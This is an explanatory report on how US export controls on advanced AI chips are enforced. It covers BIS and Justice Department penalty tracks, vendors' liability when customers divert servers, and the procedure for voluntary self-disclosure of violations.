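# US corporate self-disclosure and penalty policies in export control enforcement

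## Who enforces US export controls on chips, and how

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for goods with both civilian and military uses, including the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, destinations and buyers need a licence.

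A company that ships a chip without the necessary licence can face a civil penalty from BIS. If the violation was deliberate, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) can also prosecute the company. Both offer milder treatment to a company that makes a voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting its own suspected violation before the government learns of it. It is uncertain how much difference these offers make in the chip trade, because the company that breaks the rules may be a customer several sales away from the firm that designed the chip.

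### Which sales need a licence

Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the BIS label for countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send an advanced AI chip there or to sell one to a company headquartered there, even if the chip goes to a data centre in another country. BIS reminded exporters of the headquarters rule in May 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren described the purpose of the controls as keeping such chips away from the armed forces of US adversaries.

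BIS can approve exports that require a licence. It used to presume it would refuse applications, but in January 2026 it moved some advanced chips to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets criteria on security, testing and production.

The countries covered by licence requirements also keep changing. On 19 November 2026 BIS restored earlier requirements for China and other destinations of security concern. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those five countries BIS cited the risk of diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a buyer or country the government did not authorise. Buyers there with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

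Exports to some buyers need a licence wherever the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS regards as a threat to US national security or foreign policy. It goes out of date quickly, since a listed buyer can set up a shell company under a new name. BIS tried to fix part of this problem in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Within two months, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until 10 November 2026. Warren complained in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Miller & Chevalier also found no additions in the first half of 2026.

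### One chip, from designer to reseller

The designer of an AI chip, typically an American company, sends the design to a contract manufacturer, usually in Asia. Another company may package and test the chips. A server maker then builds them into servers, which it sells to large customers or to distributors. Distributors supply resellers, which supply the data centres or companies that will run the servers. Here "chip vendor" means a designer, contract manufacturer or server maker, but not a distributor or reseller.

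Diversion can begin at the factory, when a front company poses as a chip designer and orders advanced chips for a buyer that could not get a licence. BIS therefore requires manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls in the controlled class unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways they can rebut that presumption when the designer lacks BIS approval.

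Enforcement also targets finished servers. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) cited an indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The alleged route fits the way servers are sold. A server can leave the United States lawfully for one country and go on to another after a local company takes delivery. A distributor may know only the reseller, the reseller may be dealing with a shell company, and the chip designer may have no contract with either.

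The last gap is remote access. A customer in China can rent computing power from a data centre in a third country and use the chips over the internet. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a response to these arrangements. Data centres that use advanced chips are now subject to a licence requirement if they provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

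The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A reseller in Malaysia that sends a controlled server to China without a licence therefore violates American rules, even if no American company took part in the sale. Whether a vendor earlier in the supply chain also violated them depends largely on what it knew. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

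### A civil track and a criminal track

BIS handles civil cases through its Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), which investigates violations and receives disclosures. The basic prohibition, in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, forbids anyone to do what the EAR prohibit or fail to do what they require. It does not mention intent, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. Some other violations do require knowledge or intent, according to BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. The same guidance attributes many apparent violations to good-faith misreadings of the rules or simple carelessness, and OEE can often settle these cases with a letter.

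Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, shifted some assembly to South Korea after BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List. Its compliance staff judged the machines to be foreign-made using a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum. BIS could seek a civil penalty of that size without showing that anyone had intended to break the law.

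An export control violation is a crime only if it is wilful, which BIS's guidance describes as a deliberate intent to violate the law. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. An employee who invents an end user to get a server past the compliance department is at much greater risk of prosecution than one who misreads a technical rule. OEE also treats wilfulness as a reason for a heavier civil penalty.

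OEE can refer a case to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution even if the company came forward on its own. OEE tells the prosecutors about the disclosure, but they decide how much weight to give it. A referral does not close the civil case, so the same facts can lead to separate civil and criminal outcomes. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and also settled with BIS over sales to a Chinese military university that was buying under an alias. The combined cost was $140 million. The German manufacturer Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026 over products that went to Huawei, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's voluntary self-disclosure, cooperation and improvements to its compliance.

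Companies can report potential crimes directly to NSD's prosecutors instead of leaving the referral to OEE, and in March 2026 NSD asked them to do so. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) takes this to mean that a company with possible criminal exposure should consider going to NSD as well as BIS, and weigh the burden of dealing with a second enforcer.

### How a case can end

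The table lists outcomes from mildest to most severe within each track. The civil outcomes follow BIS's guidance. For criminal cases, the Justice Department's current policy has three routes, which LexBlog summarises as declination, a non-prosecution agreement for "near miss" cases, and heavier resolutions such as a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea.

| Track | Ending | What happens |
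|---|---|---|
| Civil | No-action letter | OEE closes the case without a sanction. |
| Civil | Warning letter | OEE describes the apparent violation and urges the company to comply, without a sanction. |
| Civil | Settlement without payment | The company accepts conditions such as staff training, with a denial order in suspense. |
| Civil | Civil penalty | The company pays a sum for each violation that OEE charges. |
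| Civil | Denial of export privileges | The company loses the right to take part in transactions under the EAR. |
| Criminal | Declination | Prosecutors decide not to charge the company, sometimes on condition that it gives up its profits. |
| Criminal | Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors hold back charges by contract while the company meets set terms. |
| Criminal | Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file charges in court but put the case on hold while the company meets set terms. |
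| Criminal | Guilty plea | The company admits the crime in court and receives a conviction. |

Neither kind of letter fully protects a company, since OEE can reopen the matter if it learns something new. Settlements without payment are for violations that are too serious for a warning but are not egregious and have not seriously harmed national security. BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For a large order of AI servers, twice the transaction value will be far higher. Many civil cases settle, and companies have good reason to settle early, because if talks fail, OEE can bring more charges than it first proposed and seek a larger penalty.

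Unlike a fine, a denial of export privileges also restricts other businesses, which may not take part in an export transaction with the denied company. For a chip vendor with most of its customers abroad, a full denial order could cost more than any likely fine. When BIS sees an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing the company first. A criminal conviction can lead to a denial of up to ten years, so a guilty plea may have civil consequences that outlast the fine.

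### Why the government depends on disclosure

Companies generally do not have to report export control violations. A person who learns of a violation "may" notify OEE, and the regulations distinguish this from required reports, where failure to report is itself a violation. There are exceptions. For example, anyone who has made a statement to BIS, such as in a licence application, must correct it when the facts change. However, if a company finds a significant violation of its own and deliberately decides not to disclose it, OEE treats that decision as an aggravating factor.

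The government can't easily get the information companies have about violations unless they disclose it. The evidence of an illegal sale is in private emails, invoices and delivery records, often in another country, and the export papers may look normal. A full disclosure gives the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) the shipping documents and the names and addresses of everyone involved. Without one, agents have to find the transaction before they can investigate it.

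BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions in July 2026 and 25 officials stationed overseas, according to Kessler, who told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Kessler asked for 669 positions and 65 overseas officials, which would cost $301 million a year, up from $122 million. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

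Critics of BIS also describe it as overworked, so the claim does not come only from the bureau, which has an incentive to make it when asking for money. Warren's letter said the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff and asked how BIS could still meet its legal duties. The longer trend is more mixed. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funded BIS positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but also that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

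### Policy changes, June 2022 to March 2026

- 30 June 2022: BIS issues a memorandum that separates minor disclosures from serious ones and promises quicker answers on the minor ones.
- 15 September 2022: The Deputy Attorney General tells every Justice Department component that prosecutes corporate crime to publish a disclosure policy, an instruction behind the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* for US attorneys.
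- 18 April 2023: BIS announces that it will hold a deliberate failure to disclose a significant violation against a company.
- 16 January 2024: BIS lets companies combine minor violations in one quarterly report.
- 16 September 2024: BIS writes its three memoranda into the EAR and changes its penalty calculation, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains.
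- May 2025: The Justice Department's Criminal Division revises its own leniency policy, which does not cover NSD's cases.
- 10 March 2026: The department adopts one Corporate Enforcement Policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, announced in the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*.
- 30 March 2026: NSD confirms that this policy governs export control cases, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*.

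## When a customer's diversion becomes the vendor's own violation

A voluntary self-disclosure concerns a company's own violation. If a buyer moves servers to China without permission, the vendor may have done nothing wrong and so have nothing of its own to disclose, or it may have broken the rules without noticing. To find out which, the vendor has to ask whether its sale needed a licence, and what it knew when it made the sale and each time it dealt with the goods afterwards.

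### Exporting without a licence

The simplest violation is shipping a controlled chip without the required licence. This violates section 764.2(a), the basic prohibition in *Part 764*, BIS's enforcement rules within the EAR, even if the exporter made an honest mistake.

A vendor can easily commit its own violation by accident under the headquarters rule, which has covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes how BIS had to explain a year later that the older headquarters rule had stayed in force throughout. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), warned exporters and resellers not to treat the pause as a "blanket safe harbor". A vendor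 that sold without a licence to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group during that year, thinking the pause covered the sale, has itself violated the rule.

A buyer may also hide its parent. Suppose a Chinese-owned cloud company in Singapore shows the vendor false ownership papers, and the vendor believes them and exports to it without a licence. Section 764.2(a) contains no exception for exporters whose customers lied to them. OEE may well close such a case with a letter, but the unlicensed export is still the vendor's own violation as well as the customer's wrongdoing, and the vendor can disclose it.

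The November 2026 rule widened this category. At the start of that month, a server maker could sell to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence. Since 19 November, the same sale without a licence has been a violation, except for some shipments already in transit.

Under section 764.2(b), a company also commits a violation if it causes, aids, induces, permits or approves someone else's violation. If a server maker wrongly tells a distributor that a server needs no licence, and the distributor relies on that and ships it to China, the distributor has made an illegal export and the server maker has caused it. A vendor is probably at risk under this provision when it contributed something besides the goods, such as a wrong classification or advice on how to route an order. The provision doesn't mention knowledge, and on a very literal reading "cause" could cover every company in the supply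 chain, since no server can reach China unless somebody built and sold it. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the separate ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation, which it would make nearly redundant.

### When the buyer diverts goods sold lawfully

Suppose a vendor sold servers in 2025 to a distributor in Thailand with no Chinese parent, and the sale needed no licence. The distributor's customer then sent the servers to China, violating the EAR by re-exporting them. The vendor's own export was lawful, and on these facts alone the vendor has nothing to disclose.

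Under section 764.2(e), no one may sell, transfer, finance, forward or service an item if they know that somebody has already broken the export rules with it, or will soon do so, or plans to. If the vendor knew in 2025 that the servers would go on to China, it committed a violation when it sold them, even though it needed no licence for Thailand.

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The definition in section 772.1, as BIS quoted it in a 2004 proposal to change it, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness without a written admission. It can do so from conscious disregard of known facts, as when a sales manager notices that the delivery address is a mail centre and ships 50 servers there anyway. It can also do so from wilful avoidance of facts, as when the manager tells staff not to ask where the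 servers will end up.

In 2004 BIS wanted to add a "reasonable person" standard and replace the words "high probability", but the older wording has survived. Under a reasonable-person standard, a company can be liable for missing what a sensible exporter would have seen, whereas the high-probability standard requires BIS to show that the company saw the facts and went ahead anyway, or deliberately avoided seeing them. A vendor with a sloppy compliance department may therefore have a better defence than one whose staff spotted the problem and wrote it down.

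BIS uses the term "red flags" for abnormal circumstances in a transaction that point to an improper use, user or destination, and advises firms in its general guidance to begin by checking for them. BIS says this guidance does not change or interpret the regulations, so ignoring a red flag is not in itself a violation, but it can be evidence of one. If a vendor saw a red flag and shipped without resolving it, BIS can argue that the vendor consciously disregarded a known fact, infer that it was aware of a high probability of diversion, and charge it with selling the goods with knowledge of a violation.

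### The May 2025 guidance on advanced chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, lists 11 red flags specific to advanced chips and the servers that contain them. The table groups these flags by subject.

| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or received far more afterwards. |
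| Address | The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use. The end user's address is a virtual office, law office or shipping company. The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list. The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence. |
| Online presence | The company has almost none, or the English and other versions of its website differ in worrying ways. |
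| Ownership and destination | The vendor cannot establish where the chips will be installed, or whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. |
| Consignee | The recipient is a business with no evident need for many chips, such as a freight forwarder or a bank. |
| Data centre | The site cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. |
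| Cloud services | A provider that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. |

Some of these flags are much stronger evidence than others. A front company set up in 2024 has no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022, but the same is true of most honest cloud companies founded during the AI boom. It is far harder to find an innocent explanation for a data centre that lacks the electricity to run the servers it has ordered. BIS does not say how many flags amount to a high probability, but a vendor that ships knowing that the customer has a short purchase history and that the end user is a virtual office is in a much weaker position than one that knows only about the purchase history.

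BIS also advises vendors to check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. Vendors should tell customers about the licence requirements before doing business, and get a signed certification that names the end user and the intended use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the equipment. BIS recommends checking this by visiting the site or using an independent auditor. It also recommends looking more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because they could be used to train AI models for Chinese companies.

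These checks help to protect an honest vendor. If it asked where the servers were going and got a plausible, documented answer, BIS will struggle to show that it knew otherwise. But a front company can sign a certification as easily as a real one, which is presumably why BIS recommends site visits. The checks can also work against a vendor, because it can no longer ship and claim ignorance once it has an alarming answer on file. Deliberately not asking does not protect it either, since BIS warned in the same guidance that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. However, a vendor that never thought to ask is harder to catch than one that asked and ignored the answer.

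BIS can also give companies knowledge by publishing what it knows. On the same day, it issued guidance that advanced chips designed in China, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, were likely made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says this "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Another law firm, Hughes Hubbard, summed up its reading of that month's documents in the title *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The red flags have a weaker effect than the Huawei guidance because they describe patterns and name no customers, so BIS would still have to show that the vendor had facts that fitted the pattern.

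### Checks on buyers after November 2026

Until November 2026, vendors had much less reason to ask who would rent a data centre's computing power. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Military uses were an exception. In the May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that a vendor might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

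The new rule covers civilian uses too. Section 744.24, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added to the EAR, applies when an exporter knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Data centres networked to work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

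A vendor therefore has to check the buyer's customers as well as the buyer. BIS says that chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. In May 2025, BIS had recommended checks largely as good practice. Vendors must now do them as part of complying with a licence requirement, though BIS's summary of the rule does not specify how much checking counts as robust.

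The last red flag in the table shows the practical difference. Suppose a data centre in the Philippines won't say whether its users are Chinese. In 2025, a vendor that shipped anyway would have taken a risk mainly if the work was military. Today BIS could infer from the refusal that the vendor knew of a use that needs a licence, which would make the sale itself an unlicensed export. Under the remote access rule, whether the vendor needed a licence depends on what it knew. The headquarters rule is stricter because the requirement depends on the buyer's actual ownership.

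A chip can also fall under the new rule without moving. If a data centre buys servers for local customers, then a year later rents most of them to a Chinese company and goes over the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. The vendor doesn't need one, but it risks a violation of its own if it learns of the change and keeps servicing the machines. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. This matters to vendors because the status of an old deployment affects whether they can safely keep servicing it.

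### Reporting duties for vendors

The November rule's reporting duty covers only the sales that exporters make without a licence to American-owned buyers in the five countries with a diversion risk. A vendor that fails to file a report violates section 764.2(i) and may also have exported without a required licence, because the exemption depends on the report.

These reports cover sales the vendor believes are lawful. They do not require it to tell the government about a suspicious customer. BIS amended ten parts of the EAR in the November rule but not Part 764, so reporting someone else's violation is still optional. BIS has a separate policy on giving credit for such reporting.

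The rule may have a larger effect indirectly, through the duty to correct statements in licence applications. Under section 764.2(g)(2), a company must write to BIS immediately once it has information that would lead a "reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change. A vendor that names a data centre in Malaysia as the end user in its application, and then hears that the servers have left the building, must report it. It cannot wait until diversion is highly probable, since the test is what a prudent person would conclude. Because vendors now need licences for many more sales in Southeast Asia, more of them will have made statements that they must correct if the facts change.

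### Servicing and selling after the vendor finds out

A vendor can also commit its first violation after the diversion, by dealing with the goods once it knows they were diverted. The ban in section 764.2(e) attaches to the item, so it applies even if someone else diverted the item and the original sale was lawful. The vendor may not buy the item back, store it, move it, finance it or service it. Replacing a failed fan in a server it knows a customer smuggled into China would violate the ban. A software update probably would too, since the list of banned acts ends with "or otherwise service, in whole or in part". Foreign companies are under the same ban, which the EAR repeats as General Prohibition Ten, so the vendor cannot pass the repair to a workshop in Kuala Lumpur that knows about the diversion.

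An earlier diversion does not by itself bar the vendor from selling servers still in its warehouse. But if the same customer orders more, the vendor has to consider whether those servers are likely to be diverted too. If it knows about the first diversion and has no convincing explanation for it, it would have great difficulty denying that it was aware of a high probability of another. Continuing to sell then is more serious than repairing servers already diverted, because it puts more chips where the controls are meant to keep them out.

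The freeze on illegally exported equipment has no expiry date. The United States lifted its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004, but the freeze still applied to equipment that companies had illegally shipped there earlier, and BIS had to write a special section of its regulations so that others could service it. Anyone who uses that section to work on low-sensitivity equipment must report to OEE within 90 days and include everything they know about how the item reached Libya. Companies that took part in the original illegal export can't use the section. BIS has previously made reporting on someone else's violation a condition of doing business, though only for old equipment in one country.

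Under BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters rule, bona fide data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR did not, "until further notice", have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. This helps operators worried about what the guidance means for chips they already have, but it does not protect a server maker that knows a customer has diverted its machines.

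### Asking permission to act

Storing diverted goods is banned, so a warehouse that discovers it is holding some could be in violation if it continues to store them. Companies in that position can ask BIS for permission under section 764.5(g). Until September 2024, only a company that had filed a voluntary self-disclosure could do so. BIS then opened the procedure to anyone, including a party that holds the goods or has an interest in them but did not break the rules, as BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) explains.

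The applicant first notifies the director of OEE that a violation has occurred, then sends a signed request to BIS's Office of Exporter Services, with a copy to OEE. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page, the request must be specific about what the applicant wants to do. The applicant must also supply much of what a self-disclosure would contain, including when and how the violation happened, the quantity, value and classification of the goods, and the names and addresses of those involved. A chip designer several sales away from the diversion may not know all of this.

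A company that does not think it has violated anything can say so in its notice, and OEE will not treat the notice as a self-disclosure if the company prefers. If BIS grants the request for permission, the activities it covers are no longer violations. Permission does not remove liability for past violations or replace a licence to send the goods to another country. BIS has no deadline for its answer. The company only has to notify OEE's director to bring the goods back to the United States, and the ordinary rules apply once they are back.

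Applying is awkward for a vendor that only suspects a violation. BIS describes the applicant as someone who is "aware that a violation has occurred", so a vendor that applies comes close to declaring that it knows of one. If BIS refuses or takes months, the vendor will find it very hard to carry on and later argue that it was unsure.

### A repair request

Suppose a server maker in California sold 64 AI servers in early 2026 to a distributor in Malaysia, which resold them to a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur. The sale needed no licence at the time, and the cloud company's papers showed Malaysian owners. In December the distributor asks the server maker to repair eight of the machines. The diagnostic files show connections from Shenzhen, and the distributor wants the spare parts sent to a freight forwarder in Hong Kong, a destination treated as part of China under US export controls.

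The server maker should hold the repair while it investigates. The connections have a possible innocent explanation, since a Chinese customer might be renting the servers over the internet while they sit in Malaysia, although the cloud company might then need a licence under the remote access rule. The Hong Kong address is harder to explain. The server maker can ask for dated photographs of the serial numbers, a site visit and the reason for the delivery address. If the answers are convincing, it can do the repair and send the parts to Malaysia, with any licence they need. If the distributor refuses to answer, BIS could reasonably say that the refusal, the connections and the Hong Kong address together made the server maker aware of a high probability of diversion. From that point the server maker is not allowed to repair the machines.

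The server maker should also review the original sale. If its file shows that a salesperson learned in early 2026 that the site had too little power for 64 servers, and the company shipped them anyway, BIS could infer that the company already had knowledge at that time. The sale would then be a violation, and the company would have to decide whether to disclose it. If the file contains no such evidence, the company has no violation of its own so far.

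Suppose the file shows no problems but the distributor won't answer. The server maker could ask BIS for permission to repair the servers, but the Office of Exporter Services considers its licensing policy for the underlying violation, and the office has little reason to help keep smuggled servers running in China. If the distributor agrees to hand over the eight machines, the server maker can bring them to California after notifying OEE and repair them there, though it may need a licence to send them out again. If the machines go to its service centre in Taiwan, the server maker needs permission even to store them.

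The server maker can also turn down the repair and tell nobody. It made no statements to BIS in a licence application for this sale, so on these facts it probably has nothing to correct, and the regulations do not require it to send OEE the diagnostic files. Staying silent becomes harder if the distributor orders more servers for the same cloud company, because the server maker would now need a licence to ship them to Malaysia, and under section 764.2(g) it may not conceal a material fact in the application.

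## Disclosing a violation to the Commerce Department

A vendor whose review shows that it broke the rules can tell OEE by filing a voluntary self-disclosure under section 764.5 of the EAR. BIS rewrote that section on 16 September 2024, and its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions; Correction* (2024) fixed a drafting instruction a month later. BIS's December 2025 text showed no further amendment, and the November 2026 chip rule changed other parts of the EAR.

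The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) handles disclosures on two tracks. It answers disclosures of minor violations quickly and asks for little paperwork, but it investigates significant ones. The company picks the track when it files, so it has to judge how serious its own violation is.

### Minor or significant

A minor or technical violation is one without aggravating factors, the circumstances that lead OEE to seek a heavier penalty. BIS's three examples are immaterial errors in the electronic shipment data that exporters file, records lost to a flood or a computer virus, and the use of one licence exception (a standing permission to export without an individual licence) when a different one would have covered the shipment. OEE has also described minor violations as good-faith misinterpretations or wrongly ticked boxes, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Further Updates to OEE's Voluntary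 Self-Disclosure Process for Minor Violations*.

A significant violation involves at least one aggravating factor, but BIS's definition refers only to section III(A) of the penalty guidelines. Paragraph A covers wilful or reckless conduct, while harm to national security comes under paragraph C. Read literally, the definition could let a server maker call an unlicensed sale of AI servers to a Chinese company minor, as long as it was an honest mistake. BIS probably did not mean this, because its explanation of the rule referred to the aggravating factors in the guidelines generally. BIS also tells companies that are unsure to follow the procedure for significant violations, which *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, describes as erring on the side of caution. A vendor that shipped advanced chips to China by mistake should follow that procedure too.

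### The short report for minor violations

For a minor violation, the company emails OEE an abbreviated report, which can be a spreadsheet. The report lists a contact person, the destination, the parties, and the number, classification and value of the items. The company can leave out much of the information OEE ordinarily requires and need not send a first notice before a quarterly report, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS further enhances voluntary self-disclosure process for minor or technical violations*. Pillsbury's *BIS Issues Additional Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* adds that BIS also limited its expectation that companies review the previous five years. OEE generally replies within 60 days of the final submission with either a notice that it plans no action or a warning letter.

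The quarterly report suits a company that ships thousands of boxes a month and regularly makes a few filing errors, since it can report them together. But BIS allows this only for violations that "occurred within the preceding quarter", so a company that finds in December 2026 that it made filing errors in 2024 probably has to report them separately. Waiting for the end of the quarter also carries a small risk, because the regulation does not backdate a quarterly report to the day the company found the error. If the government learns of the error before the company reports it, the company may lose its credit for disclosing.

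The law firm Vinson & Elkins, in *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements*, urged exporters to think carefully before using the short form and said many companies find it easier than ever to make a mistake under the changing rules. If OEE suspects aggravating factors, its director can demand a full account within 180 days. A vendor that had listed a chip shipment in the same spreadsheet as its typing errors would then have to explain why it considered the shipment minor.

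### The full procedure for significant violations

Suppose a server maker in California discovers in early December 2026 that it shipped 40 AI servers without a licence to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. It should notify the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) as soon as possible, even if it does not yet have all the facts. The first notice names a contact person and briefly describes the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. If the servers are still in transit, the company should phone OEE and confirm in writing later, because the government may still be able to stop the delivery.

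OEE writes back with the date it received the notice, and the company has 180 days from that date to deliver a full narrative. If OEE received the notice on 9 December 2026, the narrative would be due by 7 June 2027. BIS introduced this limit in *Time Limit for Completion of Voluntary Self-Disclosures* (2013).

In those six months the company reviews its exports, and OEE recommends covering the five years before the first notice. For the server maker, that means checking its sales since December 2021 for other buyers with Chinese parent companies. The narrative explains what happened, who was involved and how the company carried out its review, and lists any steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. The company attaches licences, shipping papers, invoices and internal messages. It must keep any other relevant documents until OEE asks for them or makes a final decision. An official with authority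 to sign for the company certifies that everything in the disclosure is true to the best of their knowledge.

OEE's director can extend the deadline if that would serve the government's interests or if the company reasonably needs longer, as it might when waiting for records from distributors in three countries. The company must show that it began its review promptly, worked as fast as accuracy allowed and considered interim fixes, and it must propose a timetable. In return, the director can require the company to agree to pause the statute of limitations, the period within which the government must bring a case. OEE will not consider a request that arrives after the deadline, and it may not answer one made in the final days before the deadline passes.

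### Reaching OEE before the government finds out

Under section 764.5(b)(3), a disclosure earns credit only if OEE receives it before OEE or any other US government agency has both learned the same or substantially similar information from another source and begun an investigation or inquiry into it. A company can therefore still earn credit after the FBI receives a tip, but not after the FBI opens an inquiry into it, even if the company doesn't know about the inquiry.

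The test applies to particular information, so a company under investigation for sales to one customer can still disclose unrelated sales to another. It also depends on what the government knows and has done about it, so a forthcoming newspaper story does not by itself disqualify a company at Commerce. The Justice Department was stricter with the network equipment maker Extreme Networks, which did not get a declination in October 2026 because it disclosed when press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

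The first notice protects the company while it investigates. If the full narrative arrives on time, OEE treats the whole disclosure as made on the date of the first notice, including violations that the notice did not mention. For example, if customs officers learn in February 2027 about a second shipment by the California server maker and open an inquiry, the company still gets credit for describing that shipment in a narrative that OEE receives in May, because the disclosure dates from 9 December. If the narrative arrives after the deadline, the company loses this protection, and the customs inquiry could then predate its disclosure.

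Someone else may report a violation before the company does. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and in June 2022 BIS and the Treasury gave them a code for payments that seemed designed to evade the new export controls on Russia (BIS 2022). The two agencies later extended its use to evasion worldwide. An employee may be able to claim a reward for reporting a violation, and a rival company can earn credit with BIS for doing so. In *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*, Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu therefore advise companies to consider how likely someone else is to report them.

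In the chip trade, a server maker and its distributor may both break the rules on the same shipment. If the distributor discloses first and the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) opens an inquiry before the server maker reports, the server maker's own notice would come too late to count as voluntary. A server maker that confronts its distributor with evidence of a joint violation therefore gives the distributor a reason to disclose quickly.

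### How a company can lose its credit

Timing is not the only condition. The table shows what follows from other mistakes.

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The full narrative arrives late | OEE may reduce the credit or refuse it, although being late is not a further violation. |
| The narrative arrives on time but lacks required information | It does not meet the deadline, with the same consequences as a late one. |
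| The company's review misses a violation | The company gets no credit for that violation if OEE finds it later. |
| An employee files without the full knowledge and authorisation of senior management | The firm has not made a disclosure under section 764.5. |
| The company makes a false or misleading statement in the filing | It commits a separate violation under section 764.2(g). |

Because management must approve a disclosure, a compliance officer cannot secure an early disclosure date for the company by emailing OEE on the evening of the discovery. The officer has to persuade senior managers first, and the government may open an inquiry while they deliberate. Chip vendors may also struggle to write complete narratives, because they must identify everyone involved and may have dealt only with a distributor.

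Even a perfect disclosure does not guarantee a lower penalty. OEE alone decides how much weight to give it, and aggravating factors can outweigh it. BIS also states that section 764.5 gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### What OEE does with a disclosure

For a significant violation, OEE assigns a special agent and a Commerce Department lawyer to investigate, without a deadline. It then has five possible responses:

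- tell the company that it plans to take no action;
- issue a warning letter;
- send a proposed charging letter and try to settle;
- issue a formal charging letter if there is no settlement;
- refer the matter to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution.

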